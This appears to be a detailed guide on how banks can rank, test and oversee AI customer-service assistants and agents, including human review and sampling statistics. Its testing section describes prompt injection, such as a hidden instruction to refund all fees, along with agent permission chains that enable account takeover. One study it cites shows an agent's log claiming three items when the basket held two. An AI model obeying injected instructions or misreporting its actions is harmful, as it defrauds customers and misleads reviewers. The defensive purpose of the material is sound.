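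PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that suppliers can add AI features or switch models under contracts that predate these changes. Polsinelli recommends cataloguing the embedded features. The banks at DataIQ's discussion add questions about AI to their existing supplier reviews, and some analyse employees' prompts and usage to find undeclared tools. Where the software allows it, a bank can also keep new features switched off until someone has added them to its list of AI uses.

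### Ranking uses by what could go wrong

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that the OCC considers relevant to ranking an AI use by risk. Four are especially useful for customer service. Consequence is what happens if the system is wrong, which could be a misquoted £3 fee or a wrongly refused mortgage. Reversibility matters because a bank can refund a fee in a minute but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Autonomy is how much the system can do before a person sees what it has done. The fourth is the sensitivity of the data, since an assistant that can read account histories might reveal them to the wrong person even if its job is to give out opening hours.

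The OCC combines such factors in four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out in full:

| Tier | Typical profile | Some of the OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling money-laundering alerts |
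| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions, with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summarising internal documents for credit memos; assisted research |
| 4: Low | No direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

Tools that help programmers write code are in Tier 4 if they give general assistance, but in Tier 2 if they assist with changes to internal code or data access. Crowell & Moring conclude that a tool's permissions and possible effects should decide its tier, whatever the bank calls it.

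The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A bank that writes its own formula should be careful with averages. Suppose it scores four factors from 1 to 4, with 4 the riskiest, and a payment agent gets 4 for consequence, 4 for reversibility, 3 for autonomy and 1 for data. Its average of 3 would put it in the second-highest tier, even though it can send a customer's savings to a criminal. It works better to put any use that can move money without approval in Tier 1, whatever its average.

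The tiers are also somewhat circular, because a use can qualify for Tier 3 on the grounds that a person must approve its output, yet the bank uses the tier to decide how much human oversight is necessary. An owner could obtain Tier 3 by promising that employees will approve every answer, then give them 36 seconds for each approval. The bank can avoid this by ranking every use as if it had no human oversight, and lowering the rank only when there is evidence that the oversight works. Crowell & Moring suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help provide this evidence.

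### Approving whole categories

A large bank may have hundreds of AI uses to rank. According to DataIQ, banks are moving from approving each use individually to approving categories of uses. Common, low-risk uses follow a standard route, and banks reserve detailed assessment for those that involve customer decisions, sensitive data or regulatory obligations.

DataIQ gives no figures for the time saved, but a hypothetical example shows the appeal. Suppose a bank has 430 uses, roughly as many as DBS reports, and a full assessment takes 40 hours of staff time. Assessing them all takes 17,200 hours. If 300 of them fit an approved category, and confirming that takes four hours each, the total falls to 6,400 hours. Faster approval may also make the register more complete. The bankers said that teams who see approval as a barrier are more likely to experiment on their own, without anyone else knowing.

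When a bank approves AI uses by category, it no longer looks closely at each one. Two summarising tools may fall in the same category even though one handles meeting notes and the other handles complaint letters, where a missing sentence could make a customer lose compensation. Category approval can also hide a shared weakness. If all 300 uses rely on one supplier's model, one bad update affects every one of them. The bank should therefore keep a separate register entry for each use, define categories by permissions and data, and fully assess a few randomly chosen uses each year.

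With those limits, category approval is sensible for internal tools that cannot act or reach customer data. It is a poor choice for a system that talks to customers, because forty hours of review is very little for a system that will hold millions of conversations.

### The example bank's four tiers

The OCC's lower tiers mostly describe tools for employees, so they fit customer conversations badly. Because Tier 3 requires a human in the loop, a strict reading would put almost every conversation that an assistant handles alone in Tier 2 or above, ranking a question about opening hours alongside one about mortgage arrears. The example bank adapts the tiers to the subject of the conversation and records its reasons, since an examiner may suspect it of ranking its own work too low.

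The division below is an assumption, like the bank's other figures. It splits the same total of 1,000 serious errors a month unevenly. The losses are what customers would lose if nobody caught the errors.

| Tier | Subject | Conversations a month | Serious errors | Average loss | Total loss | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making payments, releasing fraud holds | 100,000 | 100 (1 in 1,000) | £500 | £50,000 | Human in the loop for every action |
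| 2 | Debt, bereavement, disputes, loan terms | 900,000 | 180 (1 in 5,000) | £400 | £72,000 | Human on the loop; employees watch live and make any decision |
| 3 | Fees, cards and accounts | 6,000,000 | 600 (1 in 10,000) | £150 | £90,000 | Human on the loop; automatic checks and sampled reviews |
| 4 | Opening hours, help with the app | 3,000,000 | 120 (1 in 25,000) | £50 | £6,000 | Automatic checks and a small sample |

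The expected loss is 50p per conversation in Tier 1 and 1.5p in Tier 3. Tier 3 still does the most total harm because it has 60 times as many conversations as Tier 1. This ranking depends on the assumed losses. If the average Tier 1 error cost more than £900, Tier 1 would do the most harm. Money is also a crude measure of harm, because a cruel reply to a bereaved customer may cost nothing.

The table assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, which understates the danger of high volume. If 2% of Tier 3 conversations are about foreign transaction fees, the assistant answers about 4,000 such questions a day. One outdated fee document could make all of those answers wrong, and within a day the bank would have several times its usual monthly number of serious errors. Morrison Foerster lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people oversee a use. The example bank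 should record volume in the register and strengthen monitoring as it grows, even if the tier stays the same.

Human approval is affordable only for Tier 1, the top tier. If each approval takes six minutes, Tier 1 would need about 83 reviewers, at £4.2 million a year. Tier 2 would need 750. Tier 3 would need 5,000, who would cost £250 million a year, compared with a value target of £300 million.

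A conversation can also move between tiers. A customer may ask when a branch closes and then mention that she can't pay her mortgage. The assistant has to detect the change and move the conversation to Tier 2. If it doesn't, a conversation that began with a question about opening hours can end in a serious error.

### How rankings go wrong

AI uses tend to expand after approval. Suppose the example bank approves a tool that summarises complaints for staff and puts it in Tier 3. Employees begin pasting the summaries into their replies. A manager lets the tool draft whole replies, and later lets it send the routine ones. Each change seems small, but customers now learn from the tool whether the bank accepts their complaints, and it is still listed in the register as a summariser.

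Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's view that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers. But someone has to notice that the use has changed. Crowell & Moring suggests considering whether the bank can compare logs of what a system did with what it was permitted to do. A firmer safeguard is to block the system from sending messages until the owner has updated its entry in the list and compliance staff have ranked its risk again. Approvals can also expire after a year, so that someone has to check the use again.

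Owners have a reason to rank the risk of their own AI uses too low, because a lower tier means fewer tests and an earlier launch. Their managers, who have value targets to meet, may not object. Compliance staff should confirm each rank and sometimes rank a use themselves without seeing the owner's answer. If they re-rank 40 randomly chosen uses out of 200 in Tier 4 and move six of them up, around 30 of the 200 are probably ranked too low. If honest disagreement is the cause, a similar check on the higher tiers should find some uses that owners ranked too high.

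Agents create another problem because permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent looks low-risk if it only updates customers' phone numbers, only sends security codes to the number on file, or only resets passwords for customers who enter the right code. But if one agent can do all three, a thief could take over a customer's account by persuading the agent to change the phone number. The same can happen with three separate agents that pass requests to each other.

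The bank should therefore rank the whole set of permissions that an agent can use directly or through other agents. It cannot examine every combination, since even 20 permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But banks already stop an employee who changes a payee's details from also approving payments to that payee, and they can apply the same rule to agents.

### Testing before launch

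Testing usually starts with real requests. The example bank could take several thousand past conversations between customers and employees, remove personal details, and have experienced staff write down what a correct answer must contain. A random selection would include few of the hardest cases. If one conversation in 2,000 concerns a death, a set of 3,000 would probably contain one or two, so testers have to search for more of these and add them. They should also hide some cases from the developers, who could otherwise tune the assistant to pass those specific cases.

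A generative assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to ask each question more than once. If the assistant answers a question wrongly one time in 20, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and a tester who asks it 20 times still has a 36% chance.

Fixed questions also don't test how an assistant handles a conversation as it develops. Testers can check this by having another language model play the customer. They might tell it to act as a man who wants to dispute a payment, has forgotten the date and mentions halfway through that he has lost his job. The bank can run thousands of these conversations cheaply. But simulated customers may be more patient and articulate than real ones, so good results with them are weaker evidence than good results with real requests.

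Testers use hostile inputs to see what happens when somebody wants the system to fail. A tester might claim to be a bank employee, or hide an instruction to refund all fees in a document that the assistant will read, a technique called prompt injection. For an agent, the model's refusal isn't enough. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that testers need to attack the software that enforces permission limits, because watching agents obey the limits cannot establish that the limits work. At the example bank, testers could make the agent request a forbidden payment and check that the payment system rejects it.

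The number of tests limits what a bank can claim. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that 12 clean tests still allow a failure rate of about 22%, and that showing the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tests. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the example bank would need almost 30,000. Reviewing them would take 25 people a month and cost about £104,000, which is small compared with the value target. But the tests have to differ in substance, so 30,000 rewordings of a few questions would not count. Also, an assistant whose true error rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing.

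A limited release then exposes the system to a small number of real customers. The assistant might begin by drafting answers that customers never see, so that staff can compare them with what employees said. The bank could then give it 1% of Tier 3 conversations, or 60,000 a month. Fifty reviewers could read every one, and at the assumed error rate they should expect about six serious errors. The bank should choose these customers at random, because volunteers are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the people who will use the assistant later.

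Independent validators should be involved before an AI system reaches customers. They need to write some test cases themselves, because the developers' cases cover only the problems the developers thought of. They should also check that the answers the tests treat as correct are right, and they should have the authority to refuse a launch.

### Using AI to speed up validation

Validation takes skilled people a long time, and researchers have proposed agents that read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that comparing an agent's work with manual validation gives the agent too much credit. A bank that introduces an agent also digitises its evidence and automates standard tests, and much of the gain may come from those changes. The fairer method is to build the automated workflow without a language model, record which faults it finds, and credit the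 agent only for what it adds to that result.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried this scoring method on six versions of an invented credit-scoring model with five planted faults in total. The conventional automated tests reported three of them. One of the remaining two was a developer's claim of acceptable accuracy, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model had predicted 20. Five scripts stood in for agents with known habits:

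| What the script does | Faults found, of 5 | Found beyond the conventional tests, of 2 | Other failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ideal answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats what the conventional tests report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
| Adopts the developer's statements | 3 | 0 | Endorsed all 3 false statements |

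A simple count of faults gives the four flawed scripts the same score, although none of them found anything new. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added another check to the conventional tests, the count for the script that repeats their results rose from three faults to four, even though the script had not changed.

The experiment did not use a language model, so it supports the scoring method but does not show whether AI speeds up validation. The paper also calculates how much staff time an agent would have to save to pay for itself, after subtracting the time staff spend checking and correcting its work. With a fixed cost of $100,000, another $100 per validation and staff who cost $150 an hour, the agent must save about 67 hours per validation if the bank does ten, but 14 if it does 50. Large banks with many models therefore have the best chance of benefiting.

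The proposed next step is a pilot in which two validators would independently score 24 agent outputs. The pilot could show whether the method is practical, but it is far too small to establish a failure rate below 1%.

The paper's most useful evidence for banks may be about the tests themselves. An earlier version of the test suite passed all 41 of its own checks even though the program meant to compare the credit model with a reference never ran the model, so every comparison succeeded. AI-assisted reviews found this defect and eight others, but there was no comparison with reviews by people alone. The example bank can guard against the same mistake by planting a known fault in each system it tests and confirming that the tests fail.

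## Putting people in a position to catch errors

The example bank's risk tiers depend on people noticing when its AI makes a serious mistake. In experiments, people miss many AI mistakes, particularly rare ones, and reject many correct answers. How well reviewers do depends on when they see a case, what they can find out about it and how much trouble saying no causes them. A bank can improve all three, and test the result by planting known errors among the reviewers' cases.

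### Four ways to involve a person

A bank can have employees approve an AI's actions (a human in the loop) or watch them live (a human on the loop). Employees can also review cases soon afterwards, or take over when a customer asks or something triggers a handover.

| Arrangement | Suitable uses | Cases per person a month |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Payments, fraud holds and other actions that are hard to reverse | 1,200 |
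| Review soon after | Fees, cards and other matters the bank can still put right | 1,200 |
| Watching live | Debt, disputes and bereavement | 14,400 |
| Handover | Distress, complaints and requests the AI cannot deal with | 720 |

These figures are assumptions. Approving or reviewing a case takes the example bank's usual six minutes. An employee watching live follows ten five-minute conversations at once. An employee who takes over a conversation needs ten minutes to read what has happened and settle the matter.

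Approval is the only arrangement that can stop a wrong payment from leaving the bank, but it fails when people approve without looking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some give up on approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

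Criminals may exploit the same weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A bank can reduce the danger by asking for approval less often, for example only for large payments and new payees.

Reviewing conversations soon after they happen suits mistakes that take time to do harm. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer on Monday that her card has no foreign transaction fee, and a reviewer notices on Tuesday, the bank can write to her before she travels. But because no customer is waiting for the review, managers can let a backlog build up whenever the team is busy. If the review happens two weeks later, she may already have travelled and been charged.

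The example bank would need about 63 people to watch its 900,000 Tier 2 conversations live, compared with 750 to approve them all. But each five-minute conversation would get only 30 seconds of attention, and the customer reads a wrong answer as soon as it appears. Watchers are more likely to notice something that develops over several minutes, such as a customer becoming distressed. They also get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues revive a 1983 idea, the "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

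With handovers, the AI passes a conversation to a person only when one is needed. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that processes most reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes on those it cannot interpret. A bank's triggers could include a mention of a death, a missed mortgage payment or a question the customer has already asked twice. If the example bank handed over 5% of its conversations, it would need about 694 people, costing £35 million a year. But handovers catch confusion and distress much better than they catch confident mistakes, because a customer who has received a clear but wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

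### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to know the bank's rules well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and the researchers had planted some errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

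A bank reviewer faces both kinds of error. A fee of £3.50 quoted as £5.30 is like a spelling mistake, but a reviewer needs to know the rules to spot a correctly quoted fee that doesn't apply to the customer's account. Trained staff should do better at this than online workers who have just read a tutorial. To keep their knowledge fresh, reviewers could spend part of each week serving customers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff and teaching them to recognise fatigue.

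Reviewers also need to see what the system did, which may differ from what it reports. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket held only two. The example bank's reviewers should therefore check the customer's account as well as the agent's summary. An approval screen should describe the effect of an action in plain words, such as "Pay £4,000 from savings to a payee added today".

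A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In their last study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few participants, but a bank should not assume that reviewers who like a new screen are catching more errors.

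Reviewers need enough time, the authority to keep a payment on hold until somebody has investigated it, and the freedom to reject a case without making trouble for themselves. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Such a requirement is therefore a poor choice where missing an error does more harm than a false alarm. The example bank could let reviewers reject a case with one click and have a colleague write the correction. It should also avoid ranking reviewers by cases completed per hour, because every rejection would lower their score.

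Paying for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors but also rejected more correct figures, so a bank probably wants both sceptical and less sceptical people on its review team.

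### Experiments on following bad advice

The experiment closest to a bank's lending work comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times. The applicants were real people who had already decided how much of a small loan to repay or done timed arithmetic. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

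Some professionals had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a biased one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those using the biased AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's. Participants without AI advice favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men.

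Participants often went against the AI's ratings, though. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, as opposed to automation bias, which is relying on it too much. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

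These results probably carry over to loan decisions, where the AI also makes a prediction that nobody can check at the time. A bank therefore cannot leave a biased lending model in place and rely on staff to compensate, even if it warns them about the bias. The results carry over less well to questions about fees, because a reviewer can look up the right answer.

Other experiments also find both kinds of mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed an AI system's wrong advice in 9% of trials, and US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training may have helped them, but they probably also differed from the public in other ways. The experiment did not test whether people notice what an AI system leaves out, such as an assistant's failure to tell a customer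 in debt about a repayment plan.

Bank reviewers may be harder to mislead than most experimental subjects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on work that resembled their own. But experiments usually contain many errors. Beck and colleagues scored each participant on seven figures, four of which were wrong, while in the example bank's Tier 3, one conversation in 10,000 contains an error.

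### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who reads 1,200 Tier 3 conversations a month will come across a serious error about once every eight months. By then they will have approved thousands of sound conversations in a row and may no longer expect to find anything wrong.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

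Even rarer targets are harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players screened airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Serious errors in Tier 3 are at least ten times rarer than that. If reviewers at the example bank also found 27%, each would find a serious error about once every two and a half years.

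People searching images are more likely to miss a target when such targets are rare. This may not apply to bank reviewers, because reading a conversation and checking its claims differs from glancing at an X-ray. But professional radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often, so experience alone doesn't prevent the problem, and bank reviewers probably miss rare errors more often too.

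Vague instructions may cause reviewers to miss more errors. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything that belonged to a broad category. When the category objects were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. Rarity accounts for some of this difference, but the result still suggests that banks should not simply tell reviewers to look for "any harm". Banks should give them a list of questions, such as whether the quoted fee matches the schedule and whether the customer mentioned debt, with space to report anything else.

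Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Forcing people to answer more slowly does not work, and the evidence on having two people search is mixed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their attention drifted (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, that would be a reason to keep shifts short and vary the work.

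A more promising remedy is to plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that this worked because the target seemed more common. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A bank that planted only misquoted fees might therefore do little to help its reviewers notice customers in distress.

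The evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, and in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. It is therefore uncertain whether planted errors help bank reviewers, but they are still worth using because they measure how many errors reviewers find.

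### The case against relying on human review

Some critics think human oversight can do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people could provide the oversight the documents required. People follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. American judges, for example, often depart from an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and tend to do so in harmful ways.

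More seriously, Green argues that ineffective oversight legitimises a faulty system. Officials approve an algorithm they would otherwise reject, because a person will have the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on that person, who had little power over the system, instead of on the leaders who chose it. Similarly, a bank committee might rely on checks by 83 employees to approve a payment agent that makes too many mistakes, and then discipline the employee who let a bad payment through.

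Green's doubts about human oversight can be partly answered. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that are hard for anyone to make, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking a quoted fee against the published one is easier, and reviewers prevent real harm even if they find only 80% of errors.

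Green would still allow human oversight, but wants institutions to show that it works before they adopt a system that depends on it. A bank should accept this condition. If the payment agent is safe enough only when reviewers catch 95% of its errors, the bank needs evidence that they do. If the reviewers' measured performance would leave the error rate too high, the bank should not launch the system.

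### Proving that review is real

A bank has to check what reviewers do rather than rely on their word that they are careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people who used AI in everyday life, participants could describe lapses in their oversight but often did not notice them as they happened.

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer rejects or changes what the AI proposed. A low rate may mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. Suppose three teams each review 100,000 Tier 1 actions, of which 100 are wrong:

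| Team | Wrong actions rejected | Sound actions rejected | Override rate | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects at random | 0 | 100 | 0.1% | 0% |

The perfect team and the useless third team have the same override rate, and the rate of the team that approves everything is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching errors either. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly departed from the AI's advice and earned no more than people who had no AI. Setting a minimum override rate would encourage reviewers to reject sound cases. The rate is more useful for deciding when to ask questions, for example when one reviewer's rate falls to zero while colleagues with similar work still reject a few cases a week.

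Time per case is also limited as evidence of how carefully a reviewer checked. A reviewer who approves a payment in four seconds cannot have looked up the account, but one who takes six minutes may have been doing something else. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between participants' total time and their accuracy, though they did find a positive association after allowing for other differences between participants. Software can add to this evidence by recording whether the reviewer opened the fee schedule or the customer's account.

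To check whether reviewers apply the same standard, a bank gives some cases to two people who cannot see each other's verdicts and measures how often they agree. But when errors are rare, two people who approve everything agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can also overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced both people. Comparing the errors they found is a better test. If one reviewer finds 60 real errors, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, the first found 80% of the errors the second found. This suggests that the first finds about 80% of all errors, although the true figure is probably lower because some errors are hard enough for both to miss.

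The strongest evidence comes from seeded test cases, which are known errors the bank places among real work. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. In the United States, screeners must take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

Suppose the example bank seeds 200 errors among its Tier 1 approvals and reviewers find 160. Their detection rate, the share of errors they find, is:

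160 ÷ 200 = 80%

A different 200 errors would have given a slightly different result. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula, gives a range of about 74% to 85% for the true rate. The 200 reviews take only 20 hours of staff time, but the result describes the whole team. A single reviewer who finds 16 of 20 seeded errors also has a rate of 80%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is far too wide to justify discipline or a bonus.

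The result also depends on which errors the bank plants. If reviewers caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of errors that require knowledge of the rules, as the online workers did, a test with 150 slips and 50 rule errors would give a detection rate of 69%. A test with 50 slips and 150 rule errors would give 44%. The bank should base its test cases on mistakes its AI has made and report the detection rate for each type of error separately. Compliance staff should choose the cases without telling the reviewers' managers. The bank should tell reviewers that tests exist, but the tests must look like ordinary work. The payment system must block every test payment, even if a reviewer approves it.

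Reviewers could find every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the bank also needs their false alarm rate, the share of correct cases they reject. It can measure this by including cases that experienced staff have already confirmed as correct. At a 2% false alarm rate on Tier 1 actions, reviewers would hold up about 2,000 correct actions a month to stop 80 bad ones.

If reviewers catch 80% of the 100 serious errors in Tier 1 each month, 20 will still get through, or between 15 and 26 if the true detection rate lies within the interval. Stopping the other 80 would save customers £40,000 at the assumed average loss of £500, but the 83 reviewers cost nearly £350,000 a month. The main financial reason for keeping the reviewers is therefore the risk of a much larger failure, such as an agent that sends thousands of wrong payments in an hour. A payment limit built into the software may prevent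 most of that loss at far lower cost, and would give the reviewers fewer cases and more time for each.

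## What a reviewed sample can and cannot show

The example bank's reviewers see every Tier 1 action but can read only a small share of its other conversations. The bank has to use that share to judge millions of conversations that nobody reads. A random sample lets it do this with a known margin of error. The margin is wide when errors are rare, and several common situations make it wider than the usual formula gives.

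### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of all conversations contain a serious error, and a computer picks *n* of them at random from the full list. Each one has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The bank can work out the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, and treat any higher rate as implausible. Setting the expression above to 0.05 gives the formula that also limits what clean tests can prove before launch:

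*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The approximation is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

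If the example bank reviews 2,000 random conversations and finds no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.15%. But 0.15% of its 10 million monthly conversations is 15,000 serious errors, 15 times as many as the bank is assumed to have. If 1,000 customers are harmed each month, as assumed, a monthly sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no serious errors.

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors a month at that rate | Reviewers for a month | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
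|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 149,000 | fewer than 1 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 25 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 83 | over 99.9% |

The bound depends on how many conversations the bank reviews, and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the bank reviews 2,000 conversations and finds no problems, the bound is 0.15% whether the total is one million or ten million.

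The usual margin-of-error formula does not work when reviewers find no errors in a sample, because it gives an error rate of zero, plus or minus zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on medical safety studies, notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur. A bank whose reporting software uses such a method might tell its board that the error rate is exactly zero.

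The bank would have an 80% chance of completing 30,000 reviews without an error if its true error rate were about 1 in 134,000, far below the 1 in 10,000 that those reviews would establish. It can plan a larger sample to allow for a few errors, and would need about 47,000 reviews to support the same claim with one error, or about 78,000 with three. It has to fix the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps adding reviews until the result looks good gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

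An AI use can pass by luck even when everyone follows the plan. If the bank tests 20 AI uses whose error rates are all exactly at the limit, about one will pass.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual error rate. Suppose one AI use has 300 reviews with no errors, giving an upper bound of 1%, and another has 30,000 reviews with three errors, giving an upper bound of about 0.03%. A manager who compared the bounds might shut down the first use, although the bank may simply know less about it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions in this way. It recommends combining the sample with what is already known and considering the whole range of plausible rates. This is sound advice for choosing between AI uses, but a supervisor may reasonably prefer a figure that doesn't depend on the bank's own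 opinion of its system.

### Small groups of customers

A clean result across all customers can hide a serious problem for some of them. Suppose customers over 85 account for 1% of the example bank's conversations, or 100,000 a month. A random sample of 2,000 conversations will include about 20 of theirs. If all 20 are sound, the rate of serious errors for the group could still be as high as 14%, or 14,000 a month.

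Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in 5% of this group's conversations, perhaps because it misunderstands how older customers describe a payment. The 20 reviewed conversations have a 36% chance of including none of these errors. On average they will include one, which the bank's report would show as an error rate of 0.05% for all customers, so readers could not tell that the rate in this group was much higher.

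A bank under the UK's Consumer Duty has to monitor such differences, and doing so with a general sample takes far more reviewers than sampling the group directly. To get 2,000 reviews of this group from a general sample, the example bank would have to review 200,000 conversations, which would take 167 people. Two people could review 2,000 conversations drawn directly from the group.

This only works if the bank can tell who belongs to the group. Its records include customers' ages, but they may not show who has recently lost a partner or struggles to read English. Each added group also means more reviews, and 15 groups with 2,000 reviews each would need 25 reviewers. A bank could examine the groups most at risk every month and the others in turn.

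### Reviewing more of the risky conversations

In stratified sampling, statisticians divide a population into groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The example bank's risk tiers are convenient strata. Suppose the bank hires another 25 reviewers to read 30,000 conversations a month from the three tiers below Tier 1, where employees already approve every action. The reviewers could read the same share of conversations from each tier, or a larger share from Tier 2 because its errors do more harm.

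| Tier | Conversations a month | Reviews, spread evenly | Errors expected | Reviews, weighted by risk | Errors expected | Conversations each weighted review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900,000 | 2,727 | 0.5 | 15,000 | 3.0 | 60 |
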